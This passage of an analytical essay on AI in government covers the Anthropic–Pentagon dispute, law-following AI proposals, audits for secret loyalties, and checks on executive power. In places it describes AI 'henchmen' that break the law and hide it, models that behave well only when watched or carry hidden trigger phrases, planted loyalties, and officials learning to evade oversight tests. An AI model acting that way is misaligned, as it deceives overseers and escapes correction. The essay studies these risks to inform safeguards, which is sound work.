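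On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November the case was still open and the designation was still in effect.

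The two sides don't agree on what the dispute is about. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". If that is right, the company is close to useless for a large part of the Pentagon's work. Anthropic says it kept two limits, a much narrower refusal that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for nearly everything.

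Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might have gone out of business before a ruling.

### The draft clause for other agencies

On 6 March, a week after Trump's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, released a draft contract clause that would have settled the same question in advance for other AI purchases. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, it would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms. Even if a supplier had a policy against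 surveillance on its website, it could not have held the government to it.

The draft would also have reached developers that had no contract with the government. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with every provision, even though it had bought access to the model on standard terms it could not negotiate. To keep its federal business, the company would have had to find a developer willing to comply.

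The GSA published a revised clause on 17 June and asked for public comment. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version drops the sweeping licence and requires the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. The revised clause applies only where a large language model processes government data, but PilieroMazza (2026) warns that its obligations for those contracts are more detailed and easier to enforce.

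That is a real but limited concession to suppliers, because an agency could still demand "all lawful uses" in an individual negotiation, as the Pentagon did. A general rule has one advantage over separate negotiations: everyone can read it and object before it takes effect. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued for months before the public heard about it.

### If the buyer or the seller abuses its power

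The Pentagon has a good argument that a private company should not decide what an elected government may do. Suppose a legislature approves a naval blockade and the firm whose software schedules the ships refuses to support it. Voters can remove the legislators but not the firm's directors. A company's limits can also change with its owners, and people who support a ban on surveillance might not support a ban on arming a particular ally. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

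Amodei concedes that the military must make operational decisions, and says his two exceptions concern broad areas of use. He objects to autonomous weapons partly because he thinks today's models are not reliable enough. Refusing for that reason doesn't usurp the military's authority, just as a lift manufacturer doesn't usurp a building owner's authority by refusing to certify its lift for 20 passengers. The objection to surveillance is instead that it might work. Congress could settle the surveillance question for every supplier by passing a law, which would have more democratic authority than one company's terms.

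For now, limiting AI to lawful uses is a weaker restriction than it sounds. American agencies have bought location data gathered by phone apps, and AI could combine such purchases, without a warrant, into a record of where millions of people go. In an emergency, the first people to decide whether an order is lawful usually work for the person who gave it. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on President Yoon's martial law four months after he declared it. If his army had relied on an AI supplier bound to allow all lawful uses, the company would have had to guess that night whether its contract still required it to help, and a wrong guess could have put it out of business.

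A supplier that is free to refuse orders could also use that freedom to put pressure on a government. For example, a company that runs a country's benefits system could threaten to withdraw it unless ministers dropped a new tax on AI firms. It could make the threat openly and call it a matter of conscience. A government can protect itself by using several suppliers, keeping copies of open models and requiring long notice before a service ends, but these measures also make a justified refusal less effective.

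An order that has to pass through five officials is stopped if any one of them refuses, but a government that needs only one of five AI suppliers is stopped only if all five refuse. If each supplier independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing an improper use, all five refuse about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The government therefore finds a willing supplier about two times in three. Five officials in a chain, each with the same independent chance of refusing, would let the order through about three times in 10,000.

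Punishing one supplier can also change what the others do. If the sanctions against Anthropic lowered each company's chance of refusing from 80 to 50 percent, all five would refuse only 3 percent of the time. Lin found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, which suggests it meant to influence the other companies too.

Refusals trained into a model might last longer than contractual limits, because they stay with the model after delivery. But the Washington majority relied on the fact that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". It was considering tasks that the Pentagon deems authorised and necessary. A coup would not obviously qualify, but the officials who decide what is necessary might be the ones planning it. If the ruling stands, training a model to refuse improper orders gives the government a legal reason to buy a more obedient one, unless the law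 requires every supplier's model to refuse such orders.

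## The proposal that government AI must follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, argues for a law requiring every supplier's AI to refuse unlawful orders. Under the proposal, AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, would serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them.

### Loyal agents and henchmen

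A loyal agent acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that cares about the law only because breaking it might harm its principal. It would obey the law when it expected the principal to be caught otherwise, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, and break the law when the gain outweighed the risk. A developer could produce a henchman unintentionally by training an agent to serve its principal without teaching it to value the law for its own sake. Some buyers would prefer a henchman, because every legal limit makes an agent slightly less useful to the person it serves.

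Human henchmen fear prison and sometimes testify against their employers for a lighter sentence. An AI henchman would have no such fear, and its employer might be able to erase its memory. The AI might also hide its crimes from its employer, so that the employer could truthfully deny knowing about them.

Suing afterwards may not help either. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner who was rude to a guard, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would have nobody to sue. The agent is not a "person" under the statute, the medical staff were deceived, and the state in this example is immune. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers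 punishing the agents themselves, by disabling them or confiscating their assets, but finds such penalties very hard to design. Both articles therefore see advantages in agents that would comply even without a threat of punishment.

### Duties without rights

The law currently imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare telling AI to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. With their co-authors, they propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but not necessarily any rights. Small children are already in roughly the reverse position, with rights but few duties. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* argues that if a knife could detect a murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to, even though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing. Developers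 and users would still be responsible for what they did.

Many offences also require intent or knowledge, which an AI may not have. A court could infer them from the agent's instructions and written reasoning, or a legislature could define the offence by conduct alone. A court could then find that an agent wrongly stopped someone's benefits without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) disputes the comparison with human agents, arguing that AI agents "are fundamentally software" and that agency law is more useful as a list of harms to avoid than as law to apply to them directly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also starts from agency law and reaches a duty close to O'Keefe's, which is loyalty to the principal except where an act would be illegal. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks to Spanish law for an existing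 parallel to an actor without full legal personhood. Much of this dispute may be avoidable for government, because Congress could forbid agencies to use software that fails a test without deciding what kind of legal entity the software is.

### The rule and its first fragments

O'Keefe and colleagues would require agents to obey only some laws. They prioritize the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, along with basic tort law, and care much less about jaywalking. O'Keefe had taken a similar position in the online discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the idea, where he described compliance with a "defined set" of human-made rules.

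The proposal makes law, rather than a company's own ethics, the main limit on agents because elected legislatures pass laws and courts settle disputes about them. Relying on law would answer part of the objection to Anthropic writing Claude's constitution.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan favour a rule under which Congress would fund government AI agents only if an agency had shown, by a specified test, that they followed the law. They feel most strongly about agents used for surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and prisons, and would probably exempt an agent that designs leaflets for national parks. The test is the hard part, because an agent might behave well only while someone was watching, or contain a secret phrase that switched off its limits, and nobody yet knows how to rule out either possibility.

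The longer article also suggests that courts could cancel directives issued by AI henchmen, and that people harmed by them could sue the federal government for damages. It takes no firm position on banning AI agents from government, but expresses doubt that a ban would be wise, partly because officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI.

The bills that O'Keefe and colleagues found in 2025 adopted parts of the idea and applied to developers. In a California bill, vetoed in 2024, the "critical harms" included some caused by AI conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Bills in New York and Illinois used similar definitions. New York's RAISE Act has since become law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. A Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, for certain injuries when a model's conduct would have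 been a tort or crime if a human did it. A draft of the European Union's code of practice asked developers to consider a model's tendency towards "lawlessness". These measures cover developers' duties to the public and do not require a government's own agents to refuse its orders. The GSA's first draft contract clause, by contrast, would have reduced suppliers' control by overriding their limits on any lawful use.

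More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the discussions without claiming that the participants agreed.

### Questions about the executive branch

In May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter published *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda on presidents and AI. They expect AI agents to resist unlawful orders less than officials do, because agents have no conscience and no fear that a later president will prosecute them. They also expect fewer scandals to come out, because developers will build government AI to keep secrets. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people spoke up.

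Agents could also finish an unlawful action before a court had time to stop it. Victims might be unable to prove who harmed them. If an agent hacked a politician's email without identifying itself, she might never be able to show that the government had done it.

The Institute for Law & AI's copy of the agenda lists reasons to think American institutions are already under strain. Presidents have fired large numbers of inspectors general, the officials who investigate agencies from within. The government increasingly uses Justice Department opinions to shield legally doubtful acts, and people challenging its policies find it harder to get an early court order blocking them.

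The agenda has 33 numbered entries, nearly all questions, and does not propose a rule. The questions include whether agents could obey court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress, whether citizens should be able to claim damages, and whether Congress should approve each AI system for each job. Its authors disagree about how much of the government should be run by AI. The funding condition therefore remains the most concrete rule any of them has offered.

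### An order to stop payments

Suppose a statute provides that an agency "shall pay" $1,000 a month to every widow or widower who meets certain conditions, and 200,000 people meet them. On 20 March, the agency head tells the AI agents that run the payments to drop 30,000 of these people from the 1 April list. He says the programme costs too much. The order would save $30 million a month.

The proposal might not cover this order. Paying benefits is not among the coercive powers that most worry O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, although the longer article mentions that decisions about benefits can be abused. A benefits statute is also not obviously a core part of criminal or constitutional law. Cutting people off without a hearing might violate their constitutional right to due process, but Congress would have to include the programme's own statute among the laws that bind the agents to be sure of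 protecting the payments.

Under the proposal, an agent would first compare the order with the statute. The words "shall pay" leave the agency head no choice, but "may pay" might allow one. The agent would look for an amendment, an exception, a court ruling, or a sign that Congress had stopped funding the programme. It would then check whether the 30,000 people still qualified, because dropping them might be lawful if they had remarried. If they all still qualified and the statute had no exception for saving money, the agent would refuse.

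A more careful agency head could label the 30,000 names "duplicate records" and ask for their removal without mentioning money. An agent that saw only the payment list would have no reason to object. To recognize that the label was false, it would need access to the eligibility files as well as the law.

### Whose reading of the law

Now suppose the agency's lawyer writes a memo concluding that, because the statute sets no payment date, the agency can postpone payments indefinitely while it reviews the programme. The agent's response depends on whose interpretation it follows.

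| Interpretation | Likely response to the order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | Refuses | It might adopt an eccentric theory of the law |
| The agency lawyer's | Complies | The lawyer works for the agency head |
| The Justice Department's | Complies if the department accepts the memo | The department answers to the president |
| A prediction of what a court would decide | Refuses if a court would reject the memo | Some questions never reach a court |
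| An actual court ruling | Follows the ruling | It may come after 1 April |

An agent may misinterpret the law. In LegalBench, a 2023 test that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82 percent of the time. Current models should do better, but even a competent reader can reach an unorthodox conclusion, and if agents across government acted on it, they could unsettle the law.

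O'Keefe and colleagues lean toward having agents predict how a court would rule, though they don't commit to it. Federal judges do something similar when they apply state law and have to guess how the state's highest court would rule. The agent would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, since none of these makes an act legal. Prediction suits the payments case because a widow who loses $1,000 can sue. It is less suitable for rules that bind the executive branch but rarely come before a judge.

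The proposal raises a constitutional problem because presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If that office accepted the memo, an agent that still refused would be contradicting the president's interpretation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress could require agents to refuse anyway, but they want the case to be "airtight" because the Supreme Court is receptive to broad claims of presidential power. A year after they wrote, *Trump v. Slaughter* gave presidents more power to dismiss officials. A president could use the decision's reasoning to claim control over software that does officials' work.

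The agent also needs a rule for how much doubt to tolerate. For illustration, it might refuse when it thought a court was at least 80 percent likely to reject the order, comply when the likelihood was below 20 percent, and ask a person when it was in between. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the standard open, although they accept that agents should sometimes risk breaking a law. Under a statute with the plain words "shall pay", the chance of rejection might be 95 percent, so the agent would refuse. If the statute let the agency suspend payments "for good cause", the chance might be 50 percent, and the agent would ask.

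If the AI asked the agency's lawyer, it would get the same memo. It would need an answer from outside the agency and a rule for what to do while it waited. Paying all 30,000 people for another month would cost $30 million, some of which the agency could later recover. A widow could lose her home over a missed payment. In this case, the safer rule would be to keep paying until the answer arrived.

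### Refusing, recording and reporting

Even if the agents firmly refused, the money might not reach anyone. The agency head wants to stop the payments, so he could just switch off the agents. He could also ask human staff to edit the list, or buy a more obedient system. Refusal would still delay him. If replacing the agents took two weeks, the April payments would go out before he was ready.

A duty to record would require the agent to log the order, who gave it, the lawyer's memo and its own reasons for refusing. The log would not help recipients pay the rent on 1 April, but their lawyers could later use it to prove what the agency head had ordered and that the agent had told him it was unlawful. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that AI henchmen at the tax agency could pick a president's opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision. A log would make such targeting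 harder to hide, provided the officials it incriminated could not delete it.

Under a duty to report, the log would go to an outside body, such as a congressional committee. If the report went out on 20 March, lawyers would have 12 days to go to court before the payments were due. Without the report, most recipients would learn of the order when the money failed to arrive.

| Duty | What it would change | How the agency head could get around it |
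|---|---|---|
| Refuse | April's payments probably go out | Switch off or replace the agents |
| Record | Recipients can later prove what he ordered | Delete the log or declare it secret |
| Report | Lawyers can go to court before 1 April | Put pressure on the body that receives it |

O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal centres on refusal. The 2026 agenda asks whether agents should also report to Congress "in appropriate cases", but does not say which cases those are. Agents that reported too readily could produce far more false reports than real ones. If agents handled 100,000 instructions a month, ten of them unlawful, and wrongly reported 0.5 percent of the rest, the outside body would receive about 500 false reports and at most ten real ones. Three full-time staff could read them all at an hour each, but every false report might expose somebody's medical file or a secret operation. This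 is presumably why the agenda also asks whether AI could audit these systems without revealing sensitive information.

Together, the three duties would hold an AI agent to a stricter standard than the official it replaced. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though O'Keefe and colleagues note that the extent of this right is unclear. The stricter standard seems reasonable because an agent has no job or family to lose. The effect of any reports would depend on the legislatures, courts and auditors that received them.

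### Emergencies, repeated errors and bad laws

The agency head might say that the president has declared an emergency and needs the money for disaster relief. Some emergency laws let presidents move money, so the agent could not refuse automatically. It could check that the declaration existed and that the cited law covered these funds, but it would have trouble judging whether the emergency was real. It would usually have time to ask before making a payment.

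Military agents may have only seconds to decide. Two questions in the 2026 agenda are whether they should have legal limits that commanders cannot easily override, and whether an enemy could exploit those limits. For example, an enemy might fake evidence that a missile site was a hospital. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development, that military AI could stand aside in an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave the matter to human soldiers. That would work only while an army still had enough of them.

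Errors could affect far more people if every agent were a copy of one model. Suppose 400 officials each handle 500 of the 200,000 recipients, and each official has a 5 percent chance of misreading the rule on remarriage. On average, 20 officials would apply the wrong rule, affecting 10,000 people. A single model with the same 5 percent chance would apply the wrong rule to nobody or to all 200,000. People would probably notice the model's mistake sooner than the officials' mistakes, and the developer could correct every copy at once.

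A court could also change every copy at once. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one district judge with unusual views could alter how all law-following agents behave. They suggest that a panel of district judges, drawn at random from around the country, hear such disputes first. This would reduce any one judge's influence but would not catch an error in the model itself. Using models from several developers might catch such an error, but two widows in identical circumstances could then get different answers.

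A ruler might also change the law. If Congress replaced "shall pay" with "may pay", the agents could stop the payments as soon as the change took effect. In a democracy they should, because agents that kept paying under the old statute would be overruling the legislature. But a president whose party controlled Congress could legalise one abuse after another. O'Keefe and colleagues defend the law's legitimacy by pointing to elected chambers and independent courts that can strike down unconstitutional statutes. An agent could refuse to carry out an unconstitutional statute, but that protection would weaken if the president also gained control of the courts whose rulings the agent followed.

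The agency head may not need to break or change the law. Suppose the statute lets him ask for proof of marriage, and he gives all 200,000 recipients 14 days to post a paper certificate. If 15 percent missed the deadline, 30,000 people would lose their payments, as many as under the unlawful order. A law-following agent would send the letters. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral acts are legal and do not think the law should be the only limit on AI. But an agent that refused to send the letters would be acting on moral values that its developer had probably chosen.

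## Proposals to strengthen legislatures, courts and auditors

A law-following agent would send the letters demanding marriage certificates, so any objection would have to come from elsewhere. A legislature could lengthen the 14-day deadline, a court could decide whether it was fair, and an auditor could notice that 30,000 payments had stopped. All three would need access to the agents' records, staff who understand them, and powers that the agency head cannot take away.

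### Auditing a model for hidden loyalties

Questioning a secretly loyal model will not reveal its loyalty to an auditor. Forethought therefore proposes letting outside auditors examine the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code that generated the data and that code's change history. If an executive had secretly added a few thousand training examples that rewarded obedience to him, auditors might find the tampering more easily this way than by testing the model's behaviour.

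An audit covers only the version of the model that the auditors saw. To show that nobody has changed the model since, its developer could calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the billions of numbers that make up the model, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. Changing even one of those numbers would change the fingerprint. A match proves that this is the model the auditors examined, but not that they found every problem. Forethought also proposes dividing development between separate teams and having testers try to plant a loyalty in the model to check whether the auditors can find it.

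Companies may refuse to open their code to outsiders. As a fallback, Forethought proposes giving internal auditors full access and outsiders less, but the internal auditors would work for the executives most able to build a secret loyalty into the AI. A government could make full access a condition of its contracts, or a legislature could require it by law. Even with full access, if one company was far ahead of everyone else, auditors might have to use that company's AI to do the inspection.

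### Dividing control of powerful systems

Audits for hidden loyalties don't address a system that openly obeys one leader, so Forethought also proposes limiting how much force one person can command. Small groups of armed robots could report to different junior officers, so that a general would need those officers' cooperation to assemble an army. Alternatively, moving a large force together could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a court able to veto the order. Scott Alexander objects that the people approving an order could agree to share power. This objection is more serious for a handful of senior officials than for hundreds of junior officers. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that a country never let AI weapons fire on its own citizens and rely on human soldiers to respond to any uprising.

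Governments could also buy armed robots from several suppliers. Suppose a coup needs control of 40 percent of a country's armed robots, and five companies supply 20 percent each. No company could stage the coup alone by building secret loyalties into its robots. But if three of them used the same developer's AI to design or pilot their robots, that developer could corrupt 60 percent of the country's supply. Forethought therefore recommends that the underlying AI also come from several developers.

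Deciding who gets access to advanced AI is harder, because sharing a dangerous capability can help terrorists and foreign states as well as domestic watchdogs. Forethought would keep weapons research away from the public but have several government bodies oversee it. It would give hacking tools first to the people defending important systems. It would give political and strategic advice to everyone if possible, or at least to representatives of all the parties, so that a president could not use it to plan against opponents who lacked comparable advice.

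A leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, that other powerful people would defend arrangements they benefit from, and that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy chance. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of relying on contracts, since the Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms but could blacklist the company. The last point seems stronger, because a safeguard that would take a determined leader a year to remove may still stop a leader who has only a week to decide.

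### What Congress and the courts could do

Rozenshtein ended his lecture with remedies for the American presidency, warning that he was more confident in the diagnosis than in the prescription. Apart from law-following AI, his main proposals were these:

| Who would act | Remedy | Threat | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Require its approval before agencies deploy high-capability AI | A central model that agencies adopt without public debate | The president vetoes the law or interprets it narrowly |
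| Congress | Make emergencies lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed | Permanent emergency powers | The president vetoes the limit |
| An inspector general for AI | Inspect systems, including secret ones | Misuse that outsiders cannot see | The agencies win the inspector over |
| Technical advisers | Explain AI to Congress and judges | Overseers who cannot evaluate a system | Congress and judges understand it but still defer to the president |
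| Agencies that buy AI | Make suppliers explain and audit their systems | Decisions nobody can account for | Secrecy rules exempt the system |
| Courts | Treat transparency and human oversight as part of due process | Decisions people cannot contest | Judges defer to the president |

At present, a president can veto a resolution that ends an emergency, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. With a time limit, emergencies would lapse unless Congress renewed them, so a majority in either chamber could end one by refusing to renew it. The law would also have to stop a president from declaring the same emergency again the next day, and require agencies to switch off the monitoring systems they had installed.

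An inspector general inside the executive branch might soon be fired. Presidents have fired many inspectors general, and *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the president's power to dismiss officials. Congress could instead put the auditor under its own control, like the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress. The president would have a much weaker claim to fire the auditor, but the auditor could probably only publish its findings. It would also still depend on agencies for records and need staff who could understand them. Rozenshtein proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until lawmakers closed it in 1995, and letting judges appoint their own AI experts.

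New statutes need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Rozenshtein concedes that both parties want presidential power when they hold the presidency. He also asked judges and scholars to reconsider the unitary executive theory, because friction inside government may be what prevents tyranny. Eight months later the Supreme Court ruled the opposite way. He finds a more hopeful example in the 1970s, when the Senate's Church Committee investigation led to real limits on surveillance by the executive. Those limits followed public revelations, which may be less common when an agency is automated.

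### How a later government could learn the tests

Good oversight can also help a bad successor, which is the problem that Peterson models. It might happen like this at an agency that decides which charities to audit:

1. A democratic government uses AI to select charities. Because the AI can be wrong, every selection has to pass fixed tests, such as citing a risk factor and treating similar charities alike.
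2. As the AI takes on more cases, staff can check a smaller share by hand, so the government makes the tests more uniform.
3. A new president wants to punish 40 charities that criticised him. His appointees submit the list, and the system flags it because the charities share no risk factor.
4. The appointees propose auditing every charity with foreign donors except hospitals, some of which support the president. The system flags the exception.
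5. They propose auditing charities that receive foreign money and publish reports on public policy. This covers 30 of the 40 critics and no hospitals, and the system passes it.
6. They reuse the wording to withhold grants and licences. By the time a court objects, some of the charities have closed.

The records are complete, and every audit has official approval. In the simplest version of Peterson's model, the chance that at least one disguised abuse succeeds is

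1 − (1 − ρψ)^(M × N)

N is the number of decision points that AI review covers, and M is the number of versions officials can try at each. ρ is the chance that a version passes and could do serious damage, and ψ is the chance that it then lasts long enough to matter. Suppose N is 10, M is 20, ρ is 1 percent and ψ is 50 percent. These values are invented, but they show how much each of Peterson's safeguards could matter.

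| Arrangement | Chance that at least one abuse succeeds |
|---|---|
| As described | 63% |
| AI review spreads to 30 decision points | 95% |
| Officials can try only five versions at each point | 22% |
| A separate body runs the review and gives less feedback, which halves ρ | 39% |
| Faster appeals cut ψ to 10 percent | 18% |
| Fewer tries, less feedback and faster appeals together | 2% |

The calculation treats each decision point as independent. Peterson notes that a trick that works at one agency may well work at another, which would make expansion more dangerous than the formula implies.

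Standardising the tests can help up to a point, but going further can do harm. A modest amount might cut the chance that blatant abuse succeeds from 60 to 20 percent, while raising the chance that disguised abuse succeeds from 5 to 15 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds would then fall from 62 to 32 percent. Further standardisation might cut the chance for blatant abuse only to 15 percent and raise the chance for disguised abuse to 40 percent, which would bring the chance that at least one succeeds back up to 49 percent.

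Peterson proposes keeping the records that overseers read while making the tests harder for insiders to learn. An agency could send every rejected draft to an outside auditor, who would see the two failed attempts to audit the charities and could guess what the appointees wanted. Hiding the tests is more awkward because citizens also want to know the standards an agency applies to them. Limiting the number of attempts would sometimes stop an honest official from correcting a mistake.

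A later democratic government would not necessarily repair the damage. In the model, it keeps the useful records and rebuilds part of the system, then stops when further rebuilding no longer seems worthwhile. Peterson predicts that after a change of government, officially approved but publicly disputed actions will be more common where AI review is widespread and its tests are stable. The model contains no data, so researchers still need to check this prediction.

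### When a human reviewer makes a difference

Rozenshtein would require a human in the loop for critical decisions, but he warns that the requirement could become "mere rubber-stamping". In Peterson's model, one reason is that the more cases AI handles, the smaller the share staff can examine. Suppose an agency has 100,000 cases a month and enough staff to examine 10,000. If AI handles 20,000 cases, staff can examine half of them. If AI handles all 100,000, staff can examine only one in ten, and the agency has to set the system to send fewer doubtful cases to people.

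An agency could put a person's name on every decision without that person meaningfully reviewing it. A reviewer with 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, too little to decide whether medical evidence supports a refusal. To review decisions properly, she needs more time, the original evidence as well as the model's summary, and authority to reject a decision without asking the person who wanted it. She also needs assurance that she will not lose her job for disagreeing.

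To test whether an official is properly reviewing an AI model's decisions, an outside auditor could slip 50 files with known errors into her queue. If she caught 45, her review would be effective, but if she caught only five, it would be little more than a formality. Her override rate alone can't show this, because if she changes 1 percent of the decisions, the model may be very good or she may not be reading the files. The agency shouldn't choose the test files itself, since it could make the errors obvious.

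Periodic audits have a similar problem with speed. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, argue that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with AI agents, so oversight has to become continuous and rely on technology. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and an error appears just after a quarterly audit, the error could affect about 900,000 decisions before the next audit. Monitoring software might detect a jump in refusals the same day. But appointees could learn what triggers the software's alerts, just as they could learn the tests for auditing charities.

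People can't review every decision, so a legislature would have to choose which ones a named official must approve. The strongest candidates are decisions that do serious harm before anyone can appeal. An arrest takes away someone's liberty at once, so the law could require an official to read the grounds, sign the order and answer for it in court.

People who lose their benefits can lose their homes. A rule could let agents start or continue payments on their own but require an official to sign any order to stop one. At 15 minutes a case, stopping 30,000 payments would take 7,500 hours, or nearly two weeks of work for about 100 officials, any of whom could ask why the payments were being stopped. The rule would need to limit how many orders one official may sign in a day. Otherwise the agency head could assign all 30,000 to one official willing to sign them.

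Requiring a person to approve each use of force is harder when a missile defence system may have only seconds to respond. A named commander could instead approve the area, period and kinds of target in advance, and remain responsible for what the system did within those limits. Soldiers or police facing a crowd usually have longer, so there is a stronger case for requiring a person to decide each time. That person may still obey an unlawful order, but would have the chance to refuse it.

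### Better reasons or better-looking ones

Courts and legislatures often have to judge an agency by the reasons it writes down. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues that AI could make bureaucracy easier for outsiders to scrutinise. The economist Broughel (2026) replies in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that this argument assumes agencies display the reasoning they actually used.

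Suppose an agency's leaders privately decide to relax a pollution limit and then ask an AI for a 400-page analysis that answers all 10,000 public comments. Because the agency answered every comment, the rule would be easier to defend in court without being any better. Broughel argues more broadly that AI lets officials produce more without changing their incentives.

He also expects agencies to get worse information once a polished comment no longer suggests that an expert wrote it. He compares this to George Akerlof's account of the used car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling. If agencies discount every expert-sounding comment because AI might have written it, real experts have less reason to send one. Large firms already bury agencies in technical material to make it harder for everyone else to take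 part, and AI would let more people do the same.

When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 federal programme offices, almost all said that public comments had led to at least some substantive change in final rules.

In a note published with the reply, Caputo accepts that agencies might put on "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks Congress, courts and the public could use advanced AI to oversee agencies directly. For example, an AI could compare the 400 pages with the agency's previous 50 rules. It might find that the agency valued a prevented death at $12 million when it wanted a stricter limit and at $6 million when it wanted a looser one. That would expose a bad justification, but not a phone call that nobody recorded. To find out about the call, Congress would still need the power to question officials under oath, and at least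 some of those officials would have to know about it.

### Agents that work for citizens

Courts protect only people who can bring a case, and AI agents could make it easier to bring one. If a warehouse worker lost her disability claim, her agent could collect her medical records, find the rule the agency misapplied and draft an appeal before the deadline. Other agents could warn people about surveillance or a manipulative chatbot. Citizens would not need the government's permission for any of this, as long as several companies sold capable models cheaply.

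Claimants might need help to get a good agent, however. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a week-long market in which Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell items for 69 employees. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger model got better prices, and in two simulated runs the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. The people with weaker agents did not notice, and they rated the fairness of their deals almost as highly as everyone else. A claimant with a poor agent might also never learn that a better one would have won her appeal. A legislature could pay for a minimum standard of help, as many countries do with lawyers.

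Some parts of democracy would no longer serve their purpose if agents took them over. A council that consulted a minority group's agents might learn what the group wanted, but no councillor would have had to listen to its members in person. Citizens sometimes change their minds about what they want when they argue with one another, and they would lose that opportunity if agents bargained for them from fixed preferences.

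The case for keeping agents out is clearest for final decisions. People who lose a vote can see how the count worked and challenge it. They have less reason to accept a result that a model calculated from everyone's preferences in a way they can't follow. Agents could still translate, explain the options and point out common ground before people vote.

### Authority over many agents

Checking each agent separately may not show how a large group will behave. In a naming game that Baronchelli helped to run with language model agents, a group could come to strongly prefer one name even though no agent showed that preference on its own. Other researchers found that simple pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating.

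Something similar could happen in government if ten agencies let their agents share fraud warnings and the agents gradually came to treat one postcode as suspicious. Nobody would have written that rule, and each agent might pass its own audit. Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by such an outcome can reach someone with the authority to correct it.

Baronchelli would divide powers among institutions instead of relying on a single sovereign, which Thomas Hobbes thought was the cure for disorder. He thinks a single sovereign is less likely to emerge than a few platforms that each control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Markets already divide powers. On a stock market, an exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate and a court can award compensation. In the postcode case, a technical body could pause the sharing of warnings, an auditor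 with access to all ten agencies could work out how the pattern arose, and a court could order the agencies to restore payments.

The body with the power to pause a government AI system would have to act quickly. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, far too fast for a court to intervene. But a body that can stop a government system in minutes could also stop pension payments before an election, so its orders would need to expire unless a court confirmed them. Dividing powers also lets each institution claim that a problem is another's responsibility. The law could reduce that risk by naming one office that must accept complaints and pass them to the right institution.

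### What governments have adopted

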